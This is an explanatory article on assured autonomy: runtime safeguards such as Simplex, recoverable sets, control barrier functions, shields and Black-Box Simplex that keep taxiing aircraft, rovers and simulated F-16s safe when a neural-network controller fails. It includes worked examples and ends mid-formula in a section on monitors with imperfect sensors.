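# Assured autonomy: safeguards that keep a system safe when its learned component fails

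## What assured autonomy means

Assured autonomy is the branch of safety engineering that deals with machines that act without a human operator and rely partly on software trained from examples. Most of these machines are vehicles, such as aircraft, cars, ships and underwater craft. Training lets them do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a photograph, but the examples never cover every situation a machine will meet. Engineers therefore try to keep the machine safe even when the trained software is wrong, usually with a simpler component that they can check beforehand and that can override the software.

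One of the field's standard test problems is an aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing, which films the runway ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway, and a conventional controller turns those two numbers into a steering command. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about a hundred layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) presented a network for the same task that his team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, had deliberately trained badly, using only morning images. The team then ran the network at four in the afternoon.

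Collecting afternoon images to train the network is often a good way to make that aircraft safe in the afternoon, but it leaves other conditions uncovered, such as fog, snow or an insect on the lens. The operator could forbid taxiing after noon, but would lose half the day. Cofer's team kept the bad network and added separate estimates of the aircraft's position, from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a conventional program that detects the painted line. They also added a small piece of logic that can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. None of these additions depends on what the network learned. An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so it needs some other safe action.

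The network in this example is the *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The parts that Cofer's team added form the *safeguard*. Its *monitor* checks, while the system runs, whether it is still safe to follow the learned component. When the monitor detects that it is not, a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and verified in advance, takes over. On the runway, the fallback does little more than brake. Checking the learned component's commands during operation and replacing them where necessary is called *runtime assurance*. The approach depends on engineers being able to define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component, and Cofer himself questioned whether they can. They probably can for a runway with a painted line and known coordinates, but this is much less obvious for a crowded street.

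### How data fall short

A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which its developers state in advance that it is meant to work, including places, weather, light, speeds and traffic. The flight simulator tests of a Boeing taxiing network in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) illustrate such a set of conditions. The tests covered the hours from six in the morning to six in the evening and six kinds of cloud, with and without rain, but not night or snow. The aircraft taxied along 2,000 metres of one runway, starting up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

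*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in use. It can occur even within a system's operating domain, because the training data may not include every condition the developers promised to cover. For example, a network trained only on morning data faces distribution shift at four in the afternoon, even if the developers promised to cover that hour.

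Sometimes the training data include a condition but too few examples of it. Boeing's network veered off the test runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses it and hides the painted lines. Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on images from the whole range of test conditions, which fixed its problems with the time of day but not with the crossing. They then increased the share of training images taken around the crossing from a fifth to a half. After that, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres, and it performed worse on the rest of the runway. Failures caused by too few examples can at least be found, because a large enough test will include the same condition.

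A test score doesn't reveal a condition that is missing from all the collected data. Developers commonly set aside part of that data as a test set. If nobody took a photograph after noon, neither the training set nor the test set includes one, and the score can still be excellent. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) argue in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set can convey too much confidence, since it presumes that future data will mostly resemble past data. A verification panel at an October 2019 workshop, summarized in Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, *Panel Summaries and Notes*, found it difficult even to know whether a training set is large and varied enough to cover what a system might encounter.

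Data that were complete when the developers collected them can also go out of date, for example when an airport repaints its markings or a mechanic fits a different camera. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on that workshop and two later ones, warns that the surroundings of autonomous systems will evolve, may change abruptly and may include adversaries, who would pick the most harmful change. At design time, developers cannot collect images of runway markings that nobody has painted yet, so only a check that runs in operation has a chance of catching such a change.

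### Two definitions

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, includes the passage of time in its definition. Its programme page for *Assured Autonomy* defines "continual assurance" as assurance of a system's safety and functional correctness that developers provide "provisionally at design time" and then monitor, update and evaluate in operation, as the system and its environment change. Civil aviation, by contrast, assumes that developers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation begins, according to Collins Aerospace's project page.

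DARPA criticizes the older standards because they were developed around systems with a human operator and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. The second criticism is weaker than it looks. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* did all its learning offline, before use, as did the one that Cofer's team impaired, so forbidding learning in service would not have saved the aircraft at four o'clock.

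Howard Shrobe, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered a looser definition at the 2019 workshop that he called tentative. According to the notes of Humphrey and colleagues, he defined assured autonomy as the expectation that a system entrusted with its own decisions will "with high probability do what is expected" and can explain those decisions. He added that security against attack is necessary for this but not sufficient. He did not say how high the probability should be, and opinions at the time varied widely. Another speaker, Todd Humphreys, collected views on how much more reliable than human drivers a self-driving car must be. Elon Musk said twice as reliable, Ford said a hundred times, and Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye said a thousand times.

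The two definitions differ over explanation, which only Shrobe's requires. An aircraft that halts whenever its satellite position disagrees with its camera may be quite safe even if its engineers have no idea why the network went wrong, so it could meet DARPA's definition and fail Shrobe's. Explanation also doesn't guarantee safety, because a network that explained every decision well could still steer onto the grass. Explanation remains a concern, however. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the researchers behind CLARA, another DARPA programme, attribute the weak assurance of machine learning to the difficulty of explaining it.

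Topcu and colleagues agree with DARPA that assurance depends on context and that nobody can provide it once and for all. A safety argument is useful only in the environment, and under the assumptions about faults and threats, that it was designed for. In practice, then, assured autonomy means justified confidence in a stated safety claim under stated conditions, with somebody or something checking that the conditions still hold.

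### The DARPA programme

DARPA (2017) announced the Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August of that year. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, had set out the plan in a briefing dated 15 August. He began with the need for new methods, citing an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ordinary road testing would take 11 billion miles and 500 years.

The plan centres on the *assurance case*. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) describes this as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it never leaves the runway. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the position monitors detect a drift in time, that the switching logic follows the most trustworthy monitor, and that the brakes stop the aircraft in the room that remains. Each claim needs its own evidence, perhaps a record of sensor errors, a proof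 about the logic and a set of braking measurements. Writing out the case lets a sceptic identify the weak step in the reasoning.

Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- *Design for assurance* covered tools to design and verify systems with learned components before use.
- *Assurance monitoring and control* covered learning methods that respect safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect distribution shift.
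- *Dynamic assurance* meant assurance cases that software can re-evaluate while a vehicle is running. One of the funded teams, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, wanted to turn the assurance argument into a "dynamic, operational concept".
- *Integration and experimentation* supplied the vehicles and the test problems. The briefing's example was a ship that obeys the rules for avoiding collisions at sea while it trails another vessel. DARPA barred the suppliers of test vehicles from also winning contracts for the tools, which kept the two roles apart.

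The idea of *conditional evidence* ties the areas together. Neema's slides don't define the term, but the division of labour makes its meaning fairly clear, because the design teams were to give the monitoring teams conditions to watch and assumptions to validate. Suppose a design team shows that the network's position error stays below one metre whenever the camera image resembles the training images. This has the form "if A, then B", and nobody knows at design time whether A will hold in operation. A monitor therefore checks A while the vehicle is on the runway, and the assurance case may use B as long as A holds. If A fails, B may still be true, but the case no longer has support for it, and the vehicle should fall back on something else. However, the monitor can be wrong about A, and it can check only the assumptions that somebody thought to write down.

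Neema also gave numerical targets for the programme's three phases (18, 15 and 15 months). He marked the targets as illustrations and told applicants to propose their own measures.

| Measure | Position in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system the tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
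| Computing overhead of monitoring | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in a dynamic assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth of that | one hundredth | one thousandth |

The dimensions are roughly the number of quantities, such as position and speed, that describe the system's state. The last row is the most ambitious, because a thousandth of 10,000 to 100,000 is only 10 to 100 physical trials. Even 100 runs without a failure cannot by themselves rule out one that happens once in a thousand runs. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, and little physical testing would remain to expose a wrong assumption in them.

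A search found no published final assessment against these targets. After the first phase, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reported "early signs of progress" and demonstrations on air, land and underwater vehicles, but gave no figures to compare with the table. The abstract of the undated *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists tools, workshops and a competition in verifying neural networks. In May 2022, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), restated the aims.

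The closest thing to an evaluation of Assured Autonomy is DARPA's call for proposals for a later programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), issued that June while Assured Autonomy was still running. In it, DARPA credits Assured Autonomy with verification tools, monitors and recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. It also names two limits. Retraining is still the only way to repair a defect in a learned component, and it isn't guaranteed to remove the defect. A safeguard that intervenes often will keep the vehicle safe but compromise its mission. The list of limits deserves some caution, because an agency seeking proposals for a new programme has a reason to emphasise the old one's shortcomings. However, the retraining results of Fremont and colleagues at the runway crossing fit the first limit fairly well.

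### Four things called a guarantee

On the slide that states the programme's goal, Neema promised to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments". A footnote on the same slide defines assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". The difference between these two phrases can cause a good deal of confusion, because engineers use "guarantee" to mean at least four different things.

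One is compliance with a development process. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to show, in Cofer's summary, that the software implements its requirements and nothing else. Part of the evidence is structural coverage, which measures whether the tests have exercised all the code. This measure works tolerably well for hand-written programs, where different situations lead through different branches. But a neural network typically performs the same arithmetic on every image, and the 2019 panel observed that a single test case can satisfy the coverage measure while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies its inputs correctly. For example, a network trained only on morning images could reach full coverage with a single morning photograph.

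Unlike coverage, a success rate on test data is evidence about behaviour. In more than 4,000 simulated runs, Fremont and colleagues found that Boeing's original network brought the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds, and kept it there, 55% of the time. Their best retrained version did so 86% of the time. Both figures are averages over a mixture of conditions, with the time of day drawn evenly from the daylight hours. If every run had been set in the late morning, the same original network would have succeeded in almost all of them.

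Engineers make a stronger claim when they bound the probability of failure. For example, they might state with 99% confidence that the aircraft leaves the runway in fewer than one run in a thousand. This claim covers future runs and allows for chance variation in the tested ones, but it requires both to come from the same mixture of conditions. Even a true bound permits failures. An airport with a thousand such runs a day could have a failure rate just within the bound and still see an aircraft leave the runway on most days.

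In its strongest sense, "assured" means that a property has been proved to hold in every case a model allows. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets out to verify that a neural network steering a taxiing Cessna 208B at 5 metres per second will keep it on the runway and guide it towards the centre. In the model, the aircraft's sideways position *p* changes at each time step by *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*, where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the length of the step and *θ* the heading error. The model also includes a generative model, a program that produces artificial runway images in place of the camera's. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, including those no tester would have thought to try. But if the generator never produces the aircraft's own shadow, the theorem would still be true even if a real aircraft followed its shadow off the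 runway. With a safeguard, the model must describe the aircraft, its brakes and its position sensors, but it can leave out the camera images.

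## Theorems that hold whatever the learned component does

Engineers can prove that a safeguard works without knowing anything about the learned component. The proof assumes that the neural network might output any command, including the worst possible one at every moment, and shows that the vehicle stays safe anyway. Engineers can then retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the proof models the vehicle and its surroundings.

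### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s for purposes unrelated to neural networks. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), it was first used to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. Operators of industrial and military systems often kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. Sha's solution was to run the new controller alongside a simpler one that they already trusted. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the simple one and gains the abilities of the complex one.

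In a system with a learned component, the neural network takes the place of the new controller. The system repeats the same cycle, often many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller and the fallback controller each compute a command.
3. The monitor works out where the vehicle could be by the next check if it follows the learned controller.
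4. If the fallback controller could still keep the vehicle safe from all of those places, a switch passes on the learned controller's command. Otherwise it passes on the fallback controller's command.

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) require engineers to certify the fallback controller, the monitor and the switch in advance, but not the learned controller.

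The monitor can't tell whether "accelerate gently" is a safe command without knowing how far away the edge is and how well the brakes work. For some software, inspecting the output alone is enough. For example, a program can check that a list is in the right order before anyone uses it, and sort it again by a slower method if it isn't.

### The recoverable set

A vehicle can be obeying every safety rule when a crash is already unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

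For this reason Hobbs and colleagues use two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the vehicle is breaking no rule. They define it by inequalities φ(*x*) ≥ 0, where *x* is the state. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30 metres. The *recoverable set*, which they call the "safe set", is usually smaller. It contains only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the vehicle within the rules indefinitely.

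The recoverable set depends on both the vehicle and the fallback controller. A rover whose fallback can only brake has a smaller recoverable set than one whose fallback can also steer round an obstacle. But with any fallback, the vehicle cannot leave the set while the fallback is in control, because the fallback also succeeds from every state on the vehicle's path to safety.

The central theorem follows almost at once. *If the vehicle starts in the recoverable set, and the switch always hands control to the fallback controller before the vehicle can leave that set, then the vehicle never breaks a safety rule, whatever the learned component outputs.*

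To prove this, suppose the vehicle is in the recoverable set at some check. If the monitor establishes that the learned controller cannot take the vehicle out of the set before the next check, the vehicle stays in the set until then. Otherwise, the switch selects the fallback controller, which keeps the vehicle in the set. The same argument applies at every later check, so the vehicle never leaves the set. Because every state in the set obeys the rules, the vehicle never breaks one.

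The theorem does not guarantee that the system completes its mission, since a safeguard that keeps the brakes on from the start satisfies it. Phan and colleagues note that Simplex looks ahead only as far as the next check, so it cannot ensure that the system eventually reaches a goal that has no deadline. However, they designed a version meant to guarantee that a rover visits all its targets within a set time.

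### A rover approaching a drop

A rover, for example, might be driving towards a drop at 4 m/s, with a monitor that checks every half second. Between checks, its learned controller can accelerate it at 2 m/s². The fallback controller only brakes, and the brakes can slow the rover at 2 m/s².

The usual formula for stopping distance is *v*²/2*b*, where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking deceleration. Here it gives 4 metres, which correctly describes the recoverable set, because at 4 m/s the fallback can save the rover from any distance of 4 metres or more. But the monitor must switch to the fallback farther from the edge than that, because the learned controller can accelerate before the next check. Suppose the monitor finds the rover 4.1 metres from the edge and leaves the learned controller in charge, and the controller accelerates. By the next check the rover has travelled 2.25 metres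 and reached 5 m/s. It now needs 6.25 metres to stop and has only 1.85, so even with the fallback braking, it goes over the edge at about 4.2 m/s.

The monitor has to allow for that half second. If *T* is the time between checks and *a* the greatest acceleration, the rover must switch at a distance of

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*.

For this rover, that is 2.25 metres of travel plus 6.25 metres of braking from 5 m/s, or 8.5 metres in total. Engineers can reduce this to about 6.1 metres by checking more often, every quarter of a second. The monitor could also test the actual command instead of the worst possible one. If the learned controller commands a steady 4 m/s until the next check, 6 metres is enough.

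Suppose the ground near the drop is loose and allows only 1.5 m/s² of braking. A check finds the rover just over 8.5 metres from the edge, so the learned controller stays in charge and accelerates. Half a second later the rover is moving at 5 m/s with 6.25 metres left, and the fallback controller brakes. Stopping now takes about 8.3 metres, so the rover overshoots the edge by about 2.1 metres. The theorem is still true, but it assumes the rover can brake at 2 m/s², which is impossible on this ground. A single braking test on loose ground might have revealed the problem, but rechecking the proof would not have.

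Phan and colleagues applied the same worst-case reasoning to a battery. Their simulated rover had to visit a series of targets without a map and without running out of power. Its fallback was to retrace its own path to the last charging station it had passed. The monitor added up four amounts of energy:

- the most that the rover could use before the next check
- the energy to come back over that stretch
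- the energy to turn round
- the energy to retrace the path so far

The safeguard switched when the remaining charge was no more than this total. In one run it acted with 29.07 units of charge left out of 100, and the rover reached the station with 0.07. The margin could be this small only because Phan and colleagues assumed there would be no errors on the way back. If the return journey had used one per cent more energy, the rover would have been stranded.

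The same rover also illustrates a difficulty with having several safeguards. The route planner's fallback sends the rover back to the charging station, but the energy calculation is valid only if the steering software retraces the old path. Phan and colleagues therefore made the steering software switch to its fallback whenever the planner does.

### Larger systems

The recoverable set for the rover near the drop can be computed with one line of algebra, but computing it for a machine with dozens of state variables may be impractical. Hobbs and colleagues report that methods for computing such sets in advance generally don't scale to complex systems, and that the results may be far smaller than the true set. A safeguard that uses too small a set is still safe, but it intervenes when it doesn't need to.

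The monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller during operation. It predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to and starts the simulation there. It then checks that the simulated vehicle obeys every rule and ends somewhere it can stay safely, such as at rest in a clear space. Because the vehicle could stay there indefinitely, a few seconds of simulation can support a claim about all future time.

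This approach handles large systems and changing surroundings better, but it relies more on the model, because prediction errors can grow as the simulated path gets longer. The simulation also checks the path only at separate moments, so the vehicle could break a rule between checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider this good enough for most practical purposes, although a strict proof needs an extra margin.

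### Control barrier functions

The rover's switch applies either the learned controller's full command or full braking. In a car, this could wear out the machinery and make the ride unpleasant, particularly if the switch keeps alternating between the two. *Control barrier functions* allow smaller corrections.

A control barrier function *h*(*x*) is non-negative in the safe region and negative outside it. Suppose that the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the vehicle moves without one, and *g* describes the command's effect. Then *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe region, at least one command within the vehicle's limits satisfies

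∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The part before "+ α" is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The function α is increasing and equals zero when *h* is zero. Engineers often use a multiple of *h*. On the boundary of the safe region, *h* is zero, so the inequality forbids any command that would decrease *h*, and the vehicle cannot cross. Further inside, *h* may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as the vehicle nears the boundary.

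The safeguard then solves a small optimisation problem each time it receives a command from the learned component:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>learned</sub>‖², subject to the inequality above and the vehicle's limits.

If the learned component's command already satisfies the inequality, the safeguard leaves it alone. Otherwise the safeguard makes the smallest change that does.

For the rover at distance *d* from the drop, a suitable function is *h* = 4*d* − *v*², which is non-negative exactly when the rover has room to stop. Its rate of change is −2*v*(2 + *u*), where *u* is the acceleration. With α(*h*) = *h* and a speed of 4 m/s, the inequality simplifies to *u* ≤ *d*/2 − 4. The table gives the corrected command at each distance, assuming the rover arrives there at 4 m/s and the learned controller always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

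| Distance to the drop | 12 m | 10 m | 8 m | 6 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected acceleration (m/s²) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The safeguard first reduces the acceleration, then brakes gently, and reaches full braking only at 4 metres. A steeper α would make it act later and more abruptly. These figures assume that the safeguard corrects the command continuously. A rover that updates its command only twice a second needs a version of the inequality for discrete time steps, or extra margin.

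Hobbs and colleagues describe a working example called the Robotarium, a laboratory where remote users upload their own code to drive small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The operators cannot verify every user's program, so they use control barrier functions to change the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions.

Finding *h* is the hard part. The rover's distance from the drop, for example, doesn't work. The command sets the rover's acceleration, but the distance changes at a rate that depends only on the rover's speed, so the inequality would place no condition on the command.

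Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues object in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that the optimisation problem might have no solution at some point during operation. This cannot happen with a single inequality if *h* meets the definition above, because the definition requires a suitable command to exist. But a vehicle often must obey several rules at once, and these can conflict. A drop ahead may require a rover to brake while a truck close behind makes braking dangerous, even though the rover could satisfy either inequality alone. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for moments when the optimisation finds no solution, so this method may need a fallback after all.

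### Shields for reinforcement learning

Some safety rules govern the order of events, such as "never enter the loading bay until the door has stopped moving". Engineers can write these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal notation with operators such as "always" and "until". A *shield* is a safeguard that a computer derives from such a rule. Engineers use shields mainly in reinforcement learning, where a component learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

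The usual way to compute a shield is to describe the machine and its surroundings as a finite number of situations, with a finite number of actions in each. The computer first marks every situation that breaks the rule. It then marks every situation in which, whatever the machine does, the surroundings' response could lead to a marked one. For example, a robot at the closed end of an aisle hasn't collided with anything, but if a forklift could trap it there, the computer marks that situation too. The computer repeats this second step until there is nothing left to mark.

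The unmarked situations are the recoverable set. Each has at least one action that is certain to lead to another unmarked situation, and the shield blocks any action without that guarantee. The proof is then the same as for Simplex.

Developers can also discourage unsafe actions by penalising them during training. Hobbs and colleagues note that the right size of penalty is hard to choose and that penalties don't guarantee safety in operation. A shield can protect the machine during training as well, when the learned component performs worst. However, the component may not learn to avoid the accidents that the shield prevents, so removing the shield afterwards would be risky. According to Hobbs and colleagues, researchers are still working out how best to include such safeguards in training.

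Shields also become harder to compute as the number of situations grows. On a floor of 100 squares, one robot can be in 100 positions, but three robots have a million combinations and six have a trillion. The finite description must also be accurate. If a robot slides two squares on a wet floor where the description allows for only one, the shield can fail just as the rover's brakes did on loose ground.

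### Black-Box Simplex

In ordinary Simplex, engineers must verify the fallback controller before use. Mehmood and colleagues drop this requirement. Their fallback can be a neural network, even a faulty one, because the monitor checks each plan the fallback produces before the vehicle relies on it.

The design uses *permanently safe command sequences*. Such a sequence is a finite list of commands that the vehicle can carry out in order, and then go on repeating the last one for ever, without breaking a rule. For the rover, it might be a few seconds of braking followed by "stay still". The monitor always keeps one of these sequences in store, and the system works as follows:

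1. The learned controller outputs its next command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and continues with a route to safety.
3. The monitor checks whether the new sequence is permanently safe. If it is, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old one.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command in the stored sequence, and the monitor removes that command from the list.

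The *safety theorem* states that the vehicle never breaks a rule, whatever either controller outputs, if it starts with a permanently safe command sequence stored and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof resembles the one for ordinary Simplex. After the vehicle executes one command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The vehicle therefore has a permanently safe sequence at every step.

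A monitor that rejected every new sequence would satisfy this theorem but make the learned controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues address this with a *transparency theorem*, which gives conditions under which the vehicle follows the learned controller at every step. The learned controller must never output a command that rules out a safe continuation, the fallback must find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every sequence that is permanently safe. These conditions are much harder to meet than those for safety, and a neural network used as the fallback probably won't find a safe continuation every time. When it fails, the vehicle loses performance but stays safe.

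Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle and headed for the opposite side, on courses that would make them collide in the middle. The fallback used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, so the researchers had reason to expect the networks to make mistakes with more. In the first stored plan, every aircraft circled clockwise indefinitely. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

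| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex prevented dangerous encounters that the networks alone did not. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft more than a mile apart and sent them on longer detours from their intended straight lines than Black-Box Simplex did.

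With fifteen aircraft, the monitor could leave a margin of only half a foot because it simulated each plan without accounting for wind or errors in the aircraft model. Real aircraft would need a larger margin.

The simulation may also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran at about 55 times real time for each aircraft. At that rate, a laptop simulating fifteen aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code would help. If a check finishes late, the aircraft stay on their stored plan, which is still safe, but the learned controller is in charge less often.

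### The assumptions the theorems share

All of these theorems share five assumptions:

- The model of the vehicle's motion is correct.
- Disturbances, such as wind and slopes, stay within stated limits.
- The monitor knows the vehicle's state.
- The safeguard acts on time.
- A safe action is available.

For the first four, engineers can often allow for a known weakness by switching earlier. The rover example gives some idea of the cost.

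| What the monitor must allow for | Distance at which the rover must switch |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original example | 8.5 m |
| Braking of only 1.5 m/s² | 10.6 m |
| A slope that adds up to 0.2 m/s² towards the drop | 9.5 m |
| A position estimate that is up to 1 m wrong | 9.5 m |
| One missed check | 14 m |

The missed check has the largest effect, because the rover accelerates for another half second and then has to brake from 6 m/s. Missed checks are a concern with neural networks. Nesti and colleagues note that networks usually run on software and graphics processors designed for good average speed, so their response times vary a great deal. In their design, the monitor and the fallback controller run in a separate, protected part of the same chip, where a stalled or hacked network cannot delay them.

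Engineers can handle disturbances if they can put a limit on them. With control barrier functions, the command has to satisfy the inequality for every disturbance within the limit. In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor can compute all the positions a vehicle might reach instead of one predicted path. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about two milliseconds for a group of seven simulated robots. Errors in the estimated state are harder to handle when they come from a neural network that reads camera images, since nobody may know how large they can be.

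Phan and colleagues listed their assumptions in unusual detail, eleven about the rover and four about its surroundings. They assumed, for example, that the rover can stop instantly and that obstacles never move. No real rover can stop instantly, but readers can see that the proof depends on this assumption. A system can also check some assumptions of this kind while it operates, as in DARPA's plan for conditional evidence. A rover could measure its deceleration every time it slows down and switch earlier if the ground is loose.

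### When there is no safe fallback

The most serious objection to these theorems is to the last assumption, since a safe fallback may not exist or may be as hard to verify as the learned component. Cofer raised a similar doubt about his own design for taxiing aircraft.

Many vehicles have a fairly good fallback. Hobbs and colleagues observe that ground vehicles and aircraft that can land vertically can come to rest in a safe place, aeroplanes can fly in circles, and spacecraft can move into a safe orbit. The fallback doesn't have to complete the mission, so it can be much simpler than the learned component. Verifying that a rover can brake doesn't require understanding camera images, and it doesn't get harder when developers make the network larger.

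This reply is weaker in traffic. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, depending on the drivers behind it. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could steer to the side of the road and stop. But the car first has to find the side of the road and check that it is clear, which may require a camera and a neural network. The fallback would then depend on another learned component, with the same problems as the original.

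Black-Box Simplex is a good option when the fallback is too hard to verify, because it doesn't require a verified fallback. Engineers still need an accurate model, a monitor that finishes its checks in time, and a way to recognise that a plan ends safely. Black-Box Simplex doesn't help if there is no safe fallback, because then no command sequence is permanently safe and the monitor has nothing to store.

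When engineers cannot write equations that cover every dangerous situation, Nesti and colleagues use a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. They used one for a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. This is practical but gives a weaker guarantee, because a vehicle can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid an accident.

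Sometimes a system can avoid each of several dangers separately but not all of them at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. One existing design deals with the more critical danger first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground by leaving its permitted airspace. That may be the right choice, but a theorem that the aircraft always stays within that airspace would no longer hold.

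Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a safeguard when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can verify the learned component exhaustively. A safeguard adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. A very capable fallback might make the learned component unnecessary, while a crude one has a small recoverable set, so it often overrules the learned component and hinders the mission somewhat. The approach therefore works best where the task is hard but staying safe is easy, as in taxiing.

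## Theorems about safeguards that cannot see the true state

The rover near the drop can allow for a position error of up to a metre by switching to its fallback controller a metre earlier. But that one-metre bound has to be justified, which is hard when the position estimate comes from a neural network.

The problem is worse when the monitor depends on the network it is meant to check. Suppose a car's network misses a parked truck. The planner keeps the car moving, and the monitor, which uses the same list of obstacles, calculates that the road is clear. The theorems about Simplex cover every command that a learned component could output, but they don't cover an obstacle missing from the monitor's input.

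### Why checking one command at a time isn't enough

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) analyses what a monitor can guarantee when its sensors are imperfect. It starts with a flaw in a common kind of check.

Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command separately and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. Many planners, including ones not designed to evade the monitor, respond to a rejection by proposing another command. If every proposal is unsafe and the test errors are independent, the chance that the monitor admits at least one of ten proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For 50 proposals, the chance is about 92%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> for an error rate α and *k* proposals.

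The independence assumption matters a good deal. The risk after ten tries stays at 5% if one bad distance estimate causes all the errors, because the tests then fail together, but it rises to 50% if the errors never coincide. Wan and colleagues therefore conclude only that a 5% error rate per command doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate for a planner that can retry.

The remedy is to certify a whole set of commands at once. The vehicle carries out a proposed command only if it is in the set, and otherwise uses the fallback controller. Engineers must now limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. If that probability is 5% at a given check, it stays at 5% after a thousand proposals, because the monitor compares all of them with the same set.

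The first part of the paper's main theorem is that this probability equals the chance that the worst possible learned component gets an unsafe command carried out. This holds because the vehicle can carry out an unsafe proposal only if the set contains one, and if it does, a component that somehow knew the true state could pick it. So no weaker condition on the set gives a bound that holds for every learned component.

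To build the set, the monitor keeps a range of states that the readings cannot rule out, and certifies only commands that are safe in all of them. If the rover is moving at 4 m/s and its estimated distance from the drop is 9 metres, with a possible error of 1 metre, it may be only 8 metres away. The monitor therefore excludes accelerating until the next check, which requires 8.5 metres, but includes holding a steady speed, which requires 6 metres.

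The second part of the theorem covers a whole run. The probability that the vehicle ever breaks a rule is at most

Γ + Σε<sub>*t*</sub> + η.

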